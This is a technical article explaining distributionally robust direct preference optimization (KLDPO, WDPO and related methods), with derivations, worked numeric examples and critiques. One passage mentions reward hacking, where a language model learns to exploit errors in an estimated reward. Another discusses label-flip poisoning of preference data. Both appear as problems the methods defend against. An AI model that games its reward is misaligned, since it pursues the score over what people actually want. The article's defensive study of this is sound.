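# Distributionally robust direct preference optimization: training language models against the worst case over nearby preference data

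## DPO, the distribution behind its data, and worst-case training

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on people's choices between responses. Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label showing which response a person preferred. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler way to pursue the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first fits a separate reward model to the choices, then trains the language model by trial and error to score highly under that model. Instead of these two steps, DPO minimizes a single loss over a fixed dataset.

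A low average loss on a fixed preference dataset is useful only if the people and prompts in deployment resemble those sampled and the labels are mostly right. Distributionally robust variants of DPO therefore minimize the worst-case average loss over a set of data distributions close to the dataset. Several variants exist, and they differ a good deal in which distributions they include in that set.

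### From choices to a loss

DPO starts from a model of how people choose. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, supposes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden numerical reward r(x, y), and that only the difference between two rewards matters to the choice:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If their rewards differ by 1, the response with the higher reward has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95% chance.

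The second ingredient is the objective that DPO shares with RLHF. In this literature a language model is a "policy" π, and π(y|x) is the probability that it answers prompt x with response y. The reference policy π₀ is the model as it stood before preference training. The objective is to

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence here is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over responses from the trained policy π. It is zero when π matches the reference policy π₀ and grows as they become more different. β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence, so a larger β keeps π closer to π₀.

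This problem has an exact solution, and the idea behind DPO is to read the solution backwards:

- For any reward function, the best policy is π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1.
- Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy: r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x).
- Nobody can afford to compute Z(x), since it runs over every possible response. But Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there Z(x) cancels.

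What remains is a formula for the probability of an observed choice that contains no reward model at all. Write y₊ for the preferred response and y₋ for the rejected one. The log-ratio gap is

h = log(π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x)),

which measures how much more the training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one. The margin is m = βh, the probability of the observed choice is σ(m), and the DPO loss of the pair is −log σ(m), or equivalently log(1 + e^(−m)).

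Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred response a log-probability of −42 and the rejected one −40. At the start of training the two policies are identical, so h = 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. After some training, the log-probabilities are −38 and −41. The preferred response has gained 4 and the rejected one has lost 1, so h = 5. With β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, the margin is 0.5 and the loss is 0.47. With β = 0.5, their setting for summarization, the same change in the model gives a margin of 2.5 and a loss of 0.08. The larger β is more conservative because a modest change in the model already brings the loss near zero, so moving further reduces it only slightly.

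The gradient of the loss for one pair is

−β · σ(−m) · [∇ log π(y₊|x) − ∇ log π(y₋|x)].

So each step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight σ(−m) that depends on how well the model already orders the pair. In the example, the weight is 0.5 at the start, 0.38 at m = 0.5, and 0.08 at m = 2.5. On a pair that the model orders badly, say m = −10, the loss is about 10, but the weight is just under its upper limit of 1. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weight could make the language model degenerate. The limit also matters for robustness, because it bounds the effect of a single mislabeled pair in ordinary DPO, and a scheme that gives high-loss pairs extra weight in the average raises that bound.

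People also disagree with one another. If a share p of them would choose y₁ over y₂, the average loss on that pair is smallest where σ(m) = p. For p = 0.9 that means m ≈ 2.2, and β determines how far the policy must move from the reference policy to reach that margin. At β = 0.5 the odds of y₁ against y₂ rise to 81 times their value under the reference policy; at β = 0.1 they rise to about 3.5 billion times that value. Most datasets hold only one label per pair, so the observed share is 1 and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, with no finite margin that minimizes it. This is at least one mechanism behind the complaint, repeated in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025), that DPO overfits and is sensitive to noise.

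### The four parts of the data distribution

A preference dataset is a sample from some process. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, write the process as a product of four parts, and Kim and colleagues use the same product:

P(x, y₁, y₂, c) = μ(x) · π_s(y₁|x) · π_s(y₂|x) · P(c | x, y₁, y₂).

Here μ is the distribution of prompts, π_s is the policy that independently generated two responses to each prompt, and c is the preference label, which follows the Bradley–Terry model. The product is the nominal distribution. Nobody observes it directly, so in practice the dataset is used in its place.

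Any of these parts can differ between training and deployment, and a change in the prompts is the easiest to picture. In an early test, Rafailov and colleagues gave news articles to models trained to summarize Reddit posts. With GPT-4 as judge, the DPO model's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time, against 26% for a model trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. On Reddit posts the figures had been about 61% and 57%. The drop does not cleanly measure how much the shift hurt performance, because the reference summaries changed too. Rafailov and colleagues called the result initial evidence.

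DPO's derivation assumes that the reference policy generated both responses in each training pair, but public datasets often contain another model's output. For the Anthropic dialogue data (170,000 conversations), Rafailov and colleagues did not have the original model, so they fine-tuned a substitute reference policy on the preferred responses.

The preference labels can also differ between training and deployment, even when the prompts and responses are identical. Xu and colleagues give the example of a training population that mostly favors one kind of answer and a deployment population that favors the other. Annotator mistakes change labels too. A single label that contradicts those on similar pairs could therefore reflect a minority preference or a mistake, and the pair alone is not enough to tell which.

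### Training against the worst case

Ordinary DPO minimizes the average loss under the nominal distribution. Distributionally robust optimization, a framework from operations research and statistics, puts a maximization inside the minimization. With θ for the model's parameters, the robust objective of Xu and colleagues is

min over θ of [ max over P in U(ρ) of E_P[log(1 + e^(−m))] ].

The ambiguity set U(ρ) contains all distributions P whose distance from the nominal distribution is at most the radius ρ. When ρ = 0, the objective is ordinary DPO. Papers often call the inner maximization an "adversary", though most applications involve no attacker.

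The inner maximization can change which model training picks. Suppose 80% of the training pairs concern coding and 20% concern medicine. Model A has a loss of 0.2 on every coding pair and 1.2 on every medical pair, while model B has losses of 0.4 and 0.7. On the training mix, A averages 0.40 and B averages 0.46, so ordinary DPO picks A. Now suppose the ambiguity set includes mixes with up to 40% medical pairs. The worst case for both models is the 40% mix, where A averages 0.60 and B averages 0.52, so robust training picks B. B's average loss is 0.08 lower than A's if the mix shifts that far, but 0.06 higher if the mix stays the same.

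The size of a shift in the data depends on how distance is measured. By KL divergence from the old mix, the move from 20% to 40% medical pairs has size 0.6 · log(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 · log(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.105, so a KL ball with that radius just contains it. Because KL divergence compares probabilities point by point, a KL ball around a dataset contains only reweightings of the examples already there. The main alternative is the Wasserstein distance, from optimal transport theory. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) compares it to reshaping one pile of sand into another, where the effort depends on how much sand moves and how far. A Wasserstein ball can therefore contain examples that appear nowhere in the dataset, provided they are close to ones that do. Using a Wasserstein ball requires choosing a ground metric, which defines how close two preference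 pairs are.

### Two readings of the radius

*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two reasons to train against a worst case. One is overfitting, where the sample is too small to represent its source, and the other is distribution shift, where deployment draws on a different source. Both lead to the min-max form, but the radius should shrink as the dataset grows only when the concern is overfitting, because more data from the same source doesn't reduce the shift.

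If sampling error is the only concern, the radius should shrink as pairs are added, because the dataset gets closer to the true distribution. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, reports that for one kind of KL ball with radius r and N samples, the probability that the robust bound fails decays like e^(−rN). Keeping that probability at 5% requires r ≈ log(20)/N, or roughly 0.0003 for 10,000 pairs and 0.00003 for 100,000. The result is asymptotic, and this ball takes the divergence in the opposite direction from the calculation above, so the comparison with the toy case is rough. In this direction, the divergence for the shift to 40% medical pairs is about 0.09, some 300 times the radius that sampling error justifies at 10,000 pairs. Collecting more coding and medical questions in the old proportions does not reduce that divergence.

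Guarding against a real shift therefore requires a radius that stays constant as the data grows. Statisticians have tended to count this as a defect. According to *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information* (2021), a constant radius makes the robust estimate of the loss biased and inconsistent, meaning that it does not converge to the correct value even with unlimited data. Shrinking the radius restores consistency. But the "correct value" here is the loss under one fixed distribution, and a trainer who expects deployment to differ from the training population does not want to converge on that population's loss.

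Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, observe that most existing guarantees need the radius to vanish, which makes the method a tool against overfitting and not against shifts of any real size. Their own bound, for Wasserstein balls, covers the loss in the deployment environment. Roughly, the excess loss there is at most

L · (distance from the deployment distribution to the nearest member of the ambiguity set) + (a penalty that grows with ρ) + (terms that do not depend on ρ),

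where L caps how fast the loss can change from one example to a neighboring one. Widening the set reduces the distance and raises the penalty. The best radius thus depends on how far deployment lies from training, and the training data do not contain that number. Li and colleagues cite a result that reliable learning under arbitrary unknown shifts is generally impossible without some outside information.

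People usually choose the radius by cross-validation, testing candidate values on held-out data. Held-out pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, so this procedure tunes the radius for sampling error. Tuning it for a distribution shift requires data from the new population, or a guess about that population.

### Four views of what to guard against

Xu and colleagues aim to protect against shifts in the user population. They argue that preference datasets are static while users' preferences vary with region, demography, language and time, and that a model aligned to one population can fail badly with another. Their ambiguity sets, a KL ball in KLDPO and a Wasserstein ball in WDPO, cover all four parts of the data distribution at once.

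In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) focus on errors in the dataset itself, especially pairs with flipped labels. Their method, Dr. DPO, gives less weight to pairs that are probably mislabeled. An earlier method, rDPO by Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), assumes a known share of flipped labels and corrects for it. This view conflicts with the population view on how to treat a high-loss pair, which deserves more weight if it represents an under-sampled group and less if it is an error. Blanchet and colleagues make the same distinction in general terms: hedging against a shift that comes after training leads to a pessimistic min-max problem, while repairing data corrupted before training leads to an optimistic min-min one. Dr. DPO's formula is of the optimistic kind, although Wu and colleagues describe it in worst-case terms.

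Kim and colleagues object to perturbing prompts, responses and labels together, because the inner maximization can then put weight on very unlikely prompts and responses. Their method, DPO-PRO, confines the uncertainty to the labels. They argue that prompts come from a known pool and responses from a known model, so more data reduces the uncertainty about both, but human inconsistency and the errors of automated judges persist. This argument holds for sampling error but is weaker when the prompts themselves shift, since a larger sample from the old pool doesn't show what new users will ask. *TPO*, by Jian and Yang (2026), includes prompts in the uncertainty and gives labels, prompts and groups of users a radius each, while GRPO, by Ramesh and colleagues (2024), guards only against a change in the proportions of known groups.

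On the remaining view, the danger lies in the reward model. RLHF trains a language model to score highly on an estimated reward, and the model may learn to exploit errors in the estimate, a failure known as reward hacking. Xu and colleagues list several remedies in their review of the field. Yan and colleagues (2024) use an ensemble of reward models to gauge how uncertain the estimate is, and Mandal and colleagues (2025) build worst-case training into both RLHF and DPO, with total variation as the distance. Kim and colleagues mention another approach, which optimizes the policy pessimistically against a confidence set of plausible reward functions. DPO has no separate reward model, but it fits an implicit one, β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), to the same imperfect choices, so the same concern applies. χPO, by Huang and colleagues (2025), applies this kind of pessimism directly to preference optimization.

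## Guarding against a different mix of people and prompts: KL balls and the upweighting of hard pairs

Preference data comes from the annotators a company or research group managed to recruit, comparing responses to the prompts it had at hand over a few months. That mix is largely accidental, so there is little reason to expect it to match the people who later use the model. Xu and colleagues give the example of a user who feels stressed at work and asks how to stay productive. One response offers sympathy and suggests breathing and taking breaks, while the other lists practical steps such as prioritizing tasks and talking to a manager. If most annotators preferred sympathy but most deployed users want practical steps, ordinary DPO trains the model toward the response most users like less.

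Ordinary DPO gives each of the n training pairs a weight of 1/n, so a group that supplied 5% of the pairs has 5% of the weight in the average loss, whatever its share of the users. KLDPO instead uses the weights that give the highest loss within a KL ball around these equal weights. This choice makes sense if deployment brings the same kinds of people and prompts in other proportions, because the deployment distribution is then a reweighting of the training distribution. (Users unlike anyone in the dataset fall outside the ball at any radius.) The average loss on every mix inside the ball is at most the robust loss. The trainer does not have to guess which group will grow, or even know what the groups are, whereas GRPO needs a group label for every pair. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a taxonomy of optimization models, also presents robust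 DPO as protection against a shift in preferences, but warns that the type of ambiguity set, and not only its radius, determines which shifts it covers.

KLDPO also takes less compute than WDPO because it needs one gradient computation per step instead of two, so Xu and colleagues ran only KLDPO on their largest model, which has 8 billion parameters.

The method uses only the loss to determine which pairs get more weight. This is partly justified because training on the average loss tends to fit common patterns first, so pairs from people who disagree with the majority keep a high loss for longer. Mislabeled pairs also keep a high loss, which is why the Dr. DPO method of Wu and colleagues gives high-loss pairs less weight.

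### One number in place of n weights

Suppose the pairs have losses l₁, …, lₙ. The inner maximization finds the weights pᵢ, summing to 1, that make Σ pᵢlᵢ as large as possible while keeping the divergence from equal weights, KL(p ‖ uniform) = Σ pᵢ log(n·pᵢ), at or below ρ. Even with tens of thousands of weights, this problem reduces to a search over a single number.

For any λ > 0, define the tilted weights

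qᵢ(λ) = exp(lᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ/λ).

Writing out KL(p ‖ q(λ)) and rearranging gives an identity that holds for every choice of p:

Σ pᵢlᵢ = λ log E[exp(l/λ)] + λ · KL(p ‖ uniform) − λ · KL(p ‖ q(λ)),

where E is the plain average over the dataset. From here the argument is short:

- KL(p ‖ q(λ)) is never negative, so dropping the last term can only raise the right-hand side.
- Inside the ball, KL(p ‖ uniform) is at most ρ.
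- So for every λ, no weights in the ball can give an average loss above λρ + λ log E[exp(l/λ)].
- The weights q(λ) reach this limit exactly when their own divergence from uniform equals ρ.

The robust loss is therefore

inf over λ of { λρ + λ log E[exp(l/λ)] },

and the worst-case weights are proportional to exp(lᵢ/λ) at the best λ. Xu and colleagues prove both statements for the DPO loss, following earlier results in operations research. A large λ leaves the weights nearly equal, and a small λ concentrates them on the pairs with the highest loss. Once ρ reaches log n, the ball is wide enough to put all the weight on the single worst pair, and λ falls to zero. Xu and colleagues set this case aside because it almost never arises for a reasonable radius and a large dataset.

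### Four pairs at a tilt temperature of 1

Suppose four preference pairs have margins 3, 1, 0 and −2. The model orders the first two correctly, is undecided on the third, and gets the fourth wrong. In KLDPO, λ is called the tilt temperature τ when the trainer sets it by hand. At τ = 1, each pair's weight is proportional to exp(l) = 1 + e^(−m).

| Margin m | Loss | Weight in DPO | Weight in KLDPO |
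|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.25 | 0.082 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.25 | 0.107 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.25 | 0.156 |
| −2 | 2.127 | 0.25 | 0.655 |

The mean loss is 0.80 and the robust loss is 1.54. The KLDPO weights have a KL divergence of 0.375 from equal weights, so 1.54 is the highest average loss that any reweighting within that radius can produce. The dual has the same value: with ρ = 0.375, the expression in braces reaches its minimum of 1.54 at λ = 1, compared with 1.67 at λ = 0.5 and 1.72 at λ = 2.

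The fourth pair now has nearly two thirds of the weight. This is the protection the trainer wanted if the pair represents a group that is 25% of the data and may become 65% of the users. But if it is a labeling mistake, nearly two thirds of the training signal is now wrong.

### What the algorithm computes

The KLDPO training algorithm of Xu and colleagues repeats four steps:

1. Compute the DPO loss lᵢ of every pair in the batch.
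2. Give each pair a weight proportional to exp((lᵢ − mean loss)/τ).
3. Add up the losses with these weights.
4. Take a gradient step on the total.

It departs from the theory in two ways. First, the trainer fixes τ, and the radius never enters the computation. Xu and colleagues used τ = 0.1 and 0.05 for a model with 1 billion parameters, 0.005 for one with 3 billion, and 0.005 and 0.01 for one with 8 billion.

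When τ is fixed, the KL ball shrinks as the model fits the data. Suppose that training raises all four margins in the example by 2, to 5, 3, 2 and 0. At τ = 1, the weight on the hardest pair falls from 0.655 to 0.385, and the implied radius falls from 0.375 to 0.045. Reporting τ = 1 therefore doesn't specify which mixes the model is protected against. In effect, the algorithm solves a related problem that penalizes divergence at a rate of τ per unit instead of limiting it. Solving for λ from a chosen ρ would be a search over one number and would take almost no compute compared with a pass through the language model, so saving compute does not explain why the algorithm fixes τ.

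The strength of the upweighting depends on τ relative to β, so a value of τ copied from one paper to a run with a different β will upweight hard pairs by a different amount. The published values of τ look extreme beside the example, where τ = 0.05 would give the fourth pair practically all of the weight. But Xu and colleagues trained their LLaMA models with β = 0.01, which makes the margins very small. Two pairs with log-ratio gaps of 5 and −5 then have margins of 0.05 and −0.05, and their losses differ by exactly 0.05. The worse pair gets 2.7 times the weight of the better one at τ = 0.05, and about 22,000 times the weight at τ = 0.005.

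The second departure is that the weights come from the current batch (128 pairs in the LLaMA runs), not the whole dataset. Large training runs also split each batch across several processors, so each processor sees only a handful of pairs. Xu and colleagues found weights computed from so few pairs too noisy, so they gathered the losses from all processors before computing the weights. They say this gives a better estimate of the mean loss. But if the weights add up to 1, the mean cancels, because subtracting it multiplies every weight by the same factor. Gathering therefore helps when the normalization also runs over the whole batch, or when the code leaves the weights unnormalized.

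Small batches distort the weights even without noise. If the four pairs are split into two batches, with margins 3 and 1 in one and 0 and −2 in the other, each batch distributes the same total weight, and over the two steps the pairs receive 0.217, 0.283, 0.096 and 0.404. The pair with margin 1 counts almost three times as much as the pair with margin 0, though its loss is less than half as large. The weighted loss is 1.02, about a third of the way from the mean to the true robust loss. A batch of 128 reduces this distortion, but a group that supplies one pair in a thousand will be absent from most batches, and KLDPO cannot raise the group's weight in a step where none of its pairs appear.

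The pseudocode doesn't specify whether the gradient in step 4 should pass through the weights as well as the losses. If it does, each pair's weight is multiplied by 1 + (lᵢ − L)/τ, where L is the weighted loss. In the example, L = 1.54, and this factor is −0.49 for the pair with margin 3 and −0.23 for the pair with margin 1, so the step would make the model worse on the two pairs it already orders correctly. Holding the weights constant avoids this and gives the exact gradient of τ log E[exp(l/τ)]. The calculations below assume constant weights.

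### The push on a badly ordered pair

In ordinary DPO, the gradient pushes the two responses of a pair apart with strength σ(−m), which cannot exceed 1. KLDPO multiplies this by the pair's weight. At τ = 1, before normalization, the product is

(1 + e^(−m)) · σ(−m) = (1 + e^(−m)) · e^(−m)/(1 + e^(−m)) = e^(−m).

KLDPO's push on a pair has no upper limit, while DPO's stays below 1. For the four pairs, DPO's push is 0.05, 0.27, 0.50 and 0.88, and KLDPO's is 0.05, 0.37, 1.00 and 7.39. For a pair with a margin m of −10, DPO's push is just under 1 and KLDPO's is about 22,000. With τ below 1, KLDPO's push grows even faster, roughly like e^(−m/τ) for badly ordered pairs.

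Normalization restores a limit on each pair's influence, because the weights in a batch add up to 1. In a batch of 128, one pair can then supply up to the whole batch's maximum gradient, compared with at most 1/128 of it in ordinary DPO. But the ratio between two pairs' weights has no upper limit, so one very bad pair can outweigh the other 127 combined.

This makes labeling errors more harmful. Most of the theory assumes log-linear policies, in which the log-probability of a response is linear in the parameters, apart from normalization. For these policies, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) uses the fact that flipping a label changes a pair's DPO gradient by the same amount whatever the parameters are. The flip removes a push of σ(−m) in one direction and adds a push of σ(m) in the other, which always sum to 1. Under KLDPO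 at τ = 1, the sum is e^(−m) + e^m before normalization, which is 2 when the model is undecided, 7.5 at a margin of 2, and 148 at a margin of 5. So a flipped label does the most damage on the pairs where the model was most confidently right. Capping the weights would limit this effect, but the capped weights would no longer solve the worst-case problem that KLDPO starts from.

### If the model can fit every pair

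The most serious objection to reweighting is that it may not change where training ends up. A language model has billions of parameters, while a preference dataset has perhaps a hundred thousand pairs. If the model can drive the loss on every pair toward zero, the average loss and the worst-case loss both go to zero, whatever the weights. With one label per pair, the loss keeps falling however large the margin gets, so DPO and KLDPO both keep raising all the margins and differ only in which pairs they fit first.

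Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested this on three classification tasks. In Waterbirds, the model must tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs whose backgrounds usually match the bird, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, it must identify hair color in photographs of celebrities, where blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, it must judge whether one sentence follows from another, and negation words such as "never" are a misleading cue. They compared ordinary training with training on the worst of several known groups, both when run to convergence and when stopped early. The table gives each model's test accuracy, in percent, on its worst group.

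| Task | Ordinary, to convergence | Robust, to convergence | Ordinary, stopped early | Robust, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

At convergence, both kinds of model had at least 99% accuracy on the training examples of their worst group. Robust training had little left to improve, and it made almost no difference on the CelebA and MultiNLI test sets. The poor test results came from a failure to generalize from a few rare examples. Waterbirds is an exception. Robust training gained 17 points there even though both models fit the training images perfectly, so the order in which a model fits its data can sometimes affect the result.

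With early stopping, the models could no longer fit every example. Ordinary training sacrificed accuracy on the rare group, while robust training preserved it. Early stopping hurt the ordinary models so much on Waterbirds and CelebA that it is fairer to compare the early-stopped robust model with the best ordinary one. The robust model's worst-group accuracy is still higher by 26 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI, and its average accuracy is at most 3 points lower than that of ordinary training with early stopping. A much stronger penalty on the size of the parameters had a similar effect to early stopping on the two image tasks but did not help on MultiNLI, the only language task.

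So weights matter when early stopping, regularization, or limited capacity keeps the model from fitting every pair. Most DPO runs probably meet this condition. In their leaderboard experiments, Xu and colleagues trained KLDPO for two epochs, the point at which early stopping worked best for DPO. With β = 0.01, the loss on a pair falls to 0.005, the smallest τ they used, only when its log-ratio gap reaches about 530, and two short epochs are unlikely to take every pair that far. β alone does not provide the needed regularization, because with one label per pair it changes how far the policy must move to lower the loss by a given amount but does not affect whether the loss can reach zero.

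The evidence from Sagawa and colleagues applies only partly to KLDPO. Their robust models were trained with group labels, so the extra weight went to blond men as a group rather than to the images with the highest loss. KLDPO has no such labels, and within a rare group it gives the most weight to the most unusual examples.

### Does robustness to reweighting change the answer?

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, raise a different problem, which applies even when the model cannot fit the data. They studied classifiers trained against a ball defined by an f-divergence, a family of distances that includes KL. If only the error rate matters at test time, the worst reweighting moves weight from correctly classified examples to misclassified ones, and how far it can go depends only on the radius and the original error rate.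 With a KL radius of 0.105, a model with 20% errors has a worst case of 40%, and a model with 25% errors has a worst case of about 46%. As long as the worst case stays below 100%, the model with fewer errors on the training mix also has fewer in the worst case, so ranking models by worst-case accuracy is the same as ranking them by ordinary accuracy.

Models train on a smooth loss instead of the error rate, and Hu and colleagues proved two results for this case. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, robust training still yields a classifier that picks the majority label of the training distribution. For a limited model, any solution of the robust problem also solves ordinary training with a steeper loss, which reacts more strongly to outliers. They conclude that for classification the steeper loss does more harm than good.

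KLDPO at τ = 1 is an example of the second result. Since exp(l) = 1 + e^(−m), its objective is log(1 + E[e^(−m)]), which is minimized by the same model as the plain average of e^(−m). This is the exponential loss, which Hu and colleagues use as their example of a loss steeper than DPO's logistic loss. At this setting, optimizing against the worst case in the ambiguity set is therefore equivalent to replacing the logistic loss with the exponential one.

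Does the swap matter for a language model? Consider a single comparison that many annotators labeled, where a share p preferred the sympathetic response. Ordinary DPO settles at a margin of log(p/(1 − p)). Under KLDPO, the upward pushes from the majority balance the downward pushes from the minority at

m = (τ/(1 + τ)) · log(p/(1 − p)).

The sign is the same as in ordinary DPO, as expected from the theorem of Hu and colleagues. KLDPO never reverses the majority's choice in the training data, however small τ is. Even if most users in deployment want practical steps, the model still leans toward sympathy.

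But KLDPO favors the sympathetic response much less strongly than ordinary DPO does. With p = 0.8, the margin is 1.39 for ordinary DPO, 0.69 for KLDPO at τ = 1 and 0.066 at τ = 0.05. With β = 0.1, ordinary DPO makes the odds of the sympathetic response about a million times what they were under the reference policy, while KLDPO at τ = 0.05 roughly doubles them. This difference would not change a classifier's test score, because both models pick the same response. But a language model samples its responses, so the size of the margin affects what users receive. On contested questions, KLDPO therefore favors the annotators' majority less strongly, which still leaves users from the minority better off.

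This calculation needs both labels to be present for the same comparison, or at least for comparisons that the model treats alike. If each pair has one label and the model can tell the pairs apart, there is no disagreement to balance, and the interpolation objection applies in full. With one label per pair, labels conflict only if limited capacity keeps the model from fitting each pair separately.

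Hu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the width of the ball, which includes reweightings that no real population would produce. They address this by building assumptions about the structure of the shift into the ambiguity set. *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment Under Distribution Shifts* (Zhu, 2025) takes a similar approach for language models, considering the worst case only over regions of the data that matter most to human preferences. KLDPO adds no such structure, and the trainer controls only how strongly it upweights high-loss pairs. The implied radius is easy to monitor because it equals log n minus the entropy of the weights in a batch of n pairs. A value near zero means the run is effectively ordinary DPO, and a value near log n means a single pair largely determines each step.

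## Guarding against altered examples: Wasserstein balls and the distance between responses

If users in deployment phrase their questions in new ways, reweighting the old pairs cannot reproduce the change. In WDPO, the Wasserstein variant by Xu and colleagues, the worst case can include altered examples, as long as the alterations are small. Its protection therefore depends on how the trainer defines a small alteration of a text.

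### Transport between distributions

Optimal transport measures the difference between two distributions by the cheapest way of turning one into the other. It starts from a ground metric d(z, z′), the cost of moving one unit of probability from example z to example z′. A transport plan specifies how much probability goes from each example to each other example. The Wasserstein distance of order p is

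W_p(P, Q) = (min over plans of E[d(z, z′)^p])^(1/p).

Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs, and deployment differs only in that 10 of the prompts are reworded, each at a distance of 0.5 from the original. The optimal transport plan leaves 90 pairs in place and moves 10 by 0.5, so W₁ is 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.05 and W₂ is √(0.1 · 0.25) ≈ 0.16. The KL divergence of the deployment distribution from the dataset is infinite, because deployment gives probability to prompts that the dataset lacks. Zhu and colleagues say a main reason to use optimal transport in reinforcement learning is that the distance remains informative even when two distributions do not overlap at all.

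The order p determines how heavily the Wasserstein distance penalizes long moves. In a dataset of 100 equally weighted pairs, a W₁ radius of 0.05 allows every pair to move by 0.05, or a single pair to move by 5. A W₂ radius of 0.16 allows every pair to move by 0.16, but a single pair to move by only 1.6.

A change in proportions can produce a large Wasserstein distance. To raise the share of medical pairs from 20% to 40%, a transport plan has to move a fifth of the probability from coding to medicine. If a coding pair and a medical pair are 10 units apart, W₁ is 2, which is 40 times its value for the ten reworded prompts. A Wasserstein ball can therefore include the reworded data but not the new mix, while a KL ball with a radius of 0.105 does the opposite.

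### A price on movement

WDPO minimizes the highest average DPO loss over all distributions within a Wasserstein distance ρ of the data. As with KLDPO, a dual formula replaces the search over distributions. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, established the general result, which for n training pairs z₁, …, zₙ reads

robust loss = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λρ^p + (1/n) Σᵢ max over z of [l(z) − λ · d(z, zᵢ)^p] }.

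Here λ sets the penalty for moving an example. For each training pair, the inner search looks for the replacement with the highest loss after subtracting this penalty. For any transport plan within the budget, the average loss equals the average of l(z) − λ · d(z, zᵢ)^p plus λ times the average of d(z, zᵢ)^p. The first average is at most the average of the maxima, and the second term is at most λρ^p, so every λ gives an upper bound on the robust loss. It is harder to show that the bound equals the robust loss at the best λ, which requires that the loss not grow faster than d^p as examples move away. Xu and colleagues meet this condition by assuming a bounded loss on a bounded space.

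(They also write the definition of W_p without the outer root, although their dual contains ρ^p, which fits the definition with the root. Without the root and with p = 2, a radius of 0.01 would be 0.1 in the units used here.)

KLDPO's dual needs only the n losses the model has already computed, but WDPO's dual contains a separate search over all possible prompts and responses for each training pair. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, swapping just one token in a 500-token response gives 50 million candidates, and scoring each one takes a pass through the language model.

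### From a search to a gradient penalty

The way around the search is to treat examples as points in a continuous space and the loss as locally linear. Let gᵢ be the size of the gradient of the loss at pair i with respect to the input, not the parameters. Moving the pair a distance t in the worst direction raises its loss by about gᵢt. For p = 2, the inner search becomes a one-line problem:

- The maximum of gᵢt − λt² over t is gᵢ²/(4λ), at t = gᵢ/(2λ).
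- The dual is then the mean loss plus the minimum over λ of λρ² + (mean of gᵢ²)/(4λ).
- The minimum is ρ times the root mean square of the gᵢ.

So the robust loss is approximately

mean DPO loss + ρ · √((1/n) Σᵢ gᵢ²).

Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2022) proved this link in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* for a broad class of losses, including non-convex losses and those with kinks. Xu and colleagues base their algorithm on it.

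For the DPO loss, gᵢ = σ(−m) · β · (size of the gradient of the log-ratio gap h with respect to the input). If the last two factors multiply to 2 for each of the four earlier pairs, with margins 3, 1, 0 and −2, then the gᵢ are 0.09, 0.54, 1.00 and 1.76, and their root mean square is 1.05. With ρ = 0.1, the penalty is about 0.10, which raises the loss from 0.80 to 0.90. The worst-case distribution moves the pairs by 0.009, 0.051, 0.095 and 0.168, so the pair that the model orders worst moves furthest. Each pair keeps its weight of one quarter, whereas KLDPO gave the worst-ordered pair two thirds of the weight.

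Training can lower this penalty by making h flatter, so that a small change in the text changes the model's preference less, which is the purpose of the method. It can also raise the margins, which shrinks σ(−m), but ordinary DPO already does that. At a margin of 10, σ(−m) is about 0.00005, so the penalty on that pair nearly vanishes unless h is extremely steep. A model that fits every pair with a large margin thus has little loss and little penalty, so the interpolation objection to KLDPO also applies to WDPO.

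### Why the proof needs a shrinking radius

The linear approximation is good only for short moves. For p = 2, Gao and colleagues show that the penalty differs from the true increase in loss by an error of order ρ². Xu and colleagues set ρ proportional to 1/√n when they use this result, so the penalty shrinks like 1/√n and the error like 1/n. With 10,000 pairs and ρ = 0.01, the error is around a hundredth of the penalty if the constants are similar.

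That schedule suits sampling error, because the error of an average over n samples also shrinks like 1/√n. A shift between populations calls for a fixed radius, and then the remainder stays the same size no matter how many pairs there are.

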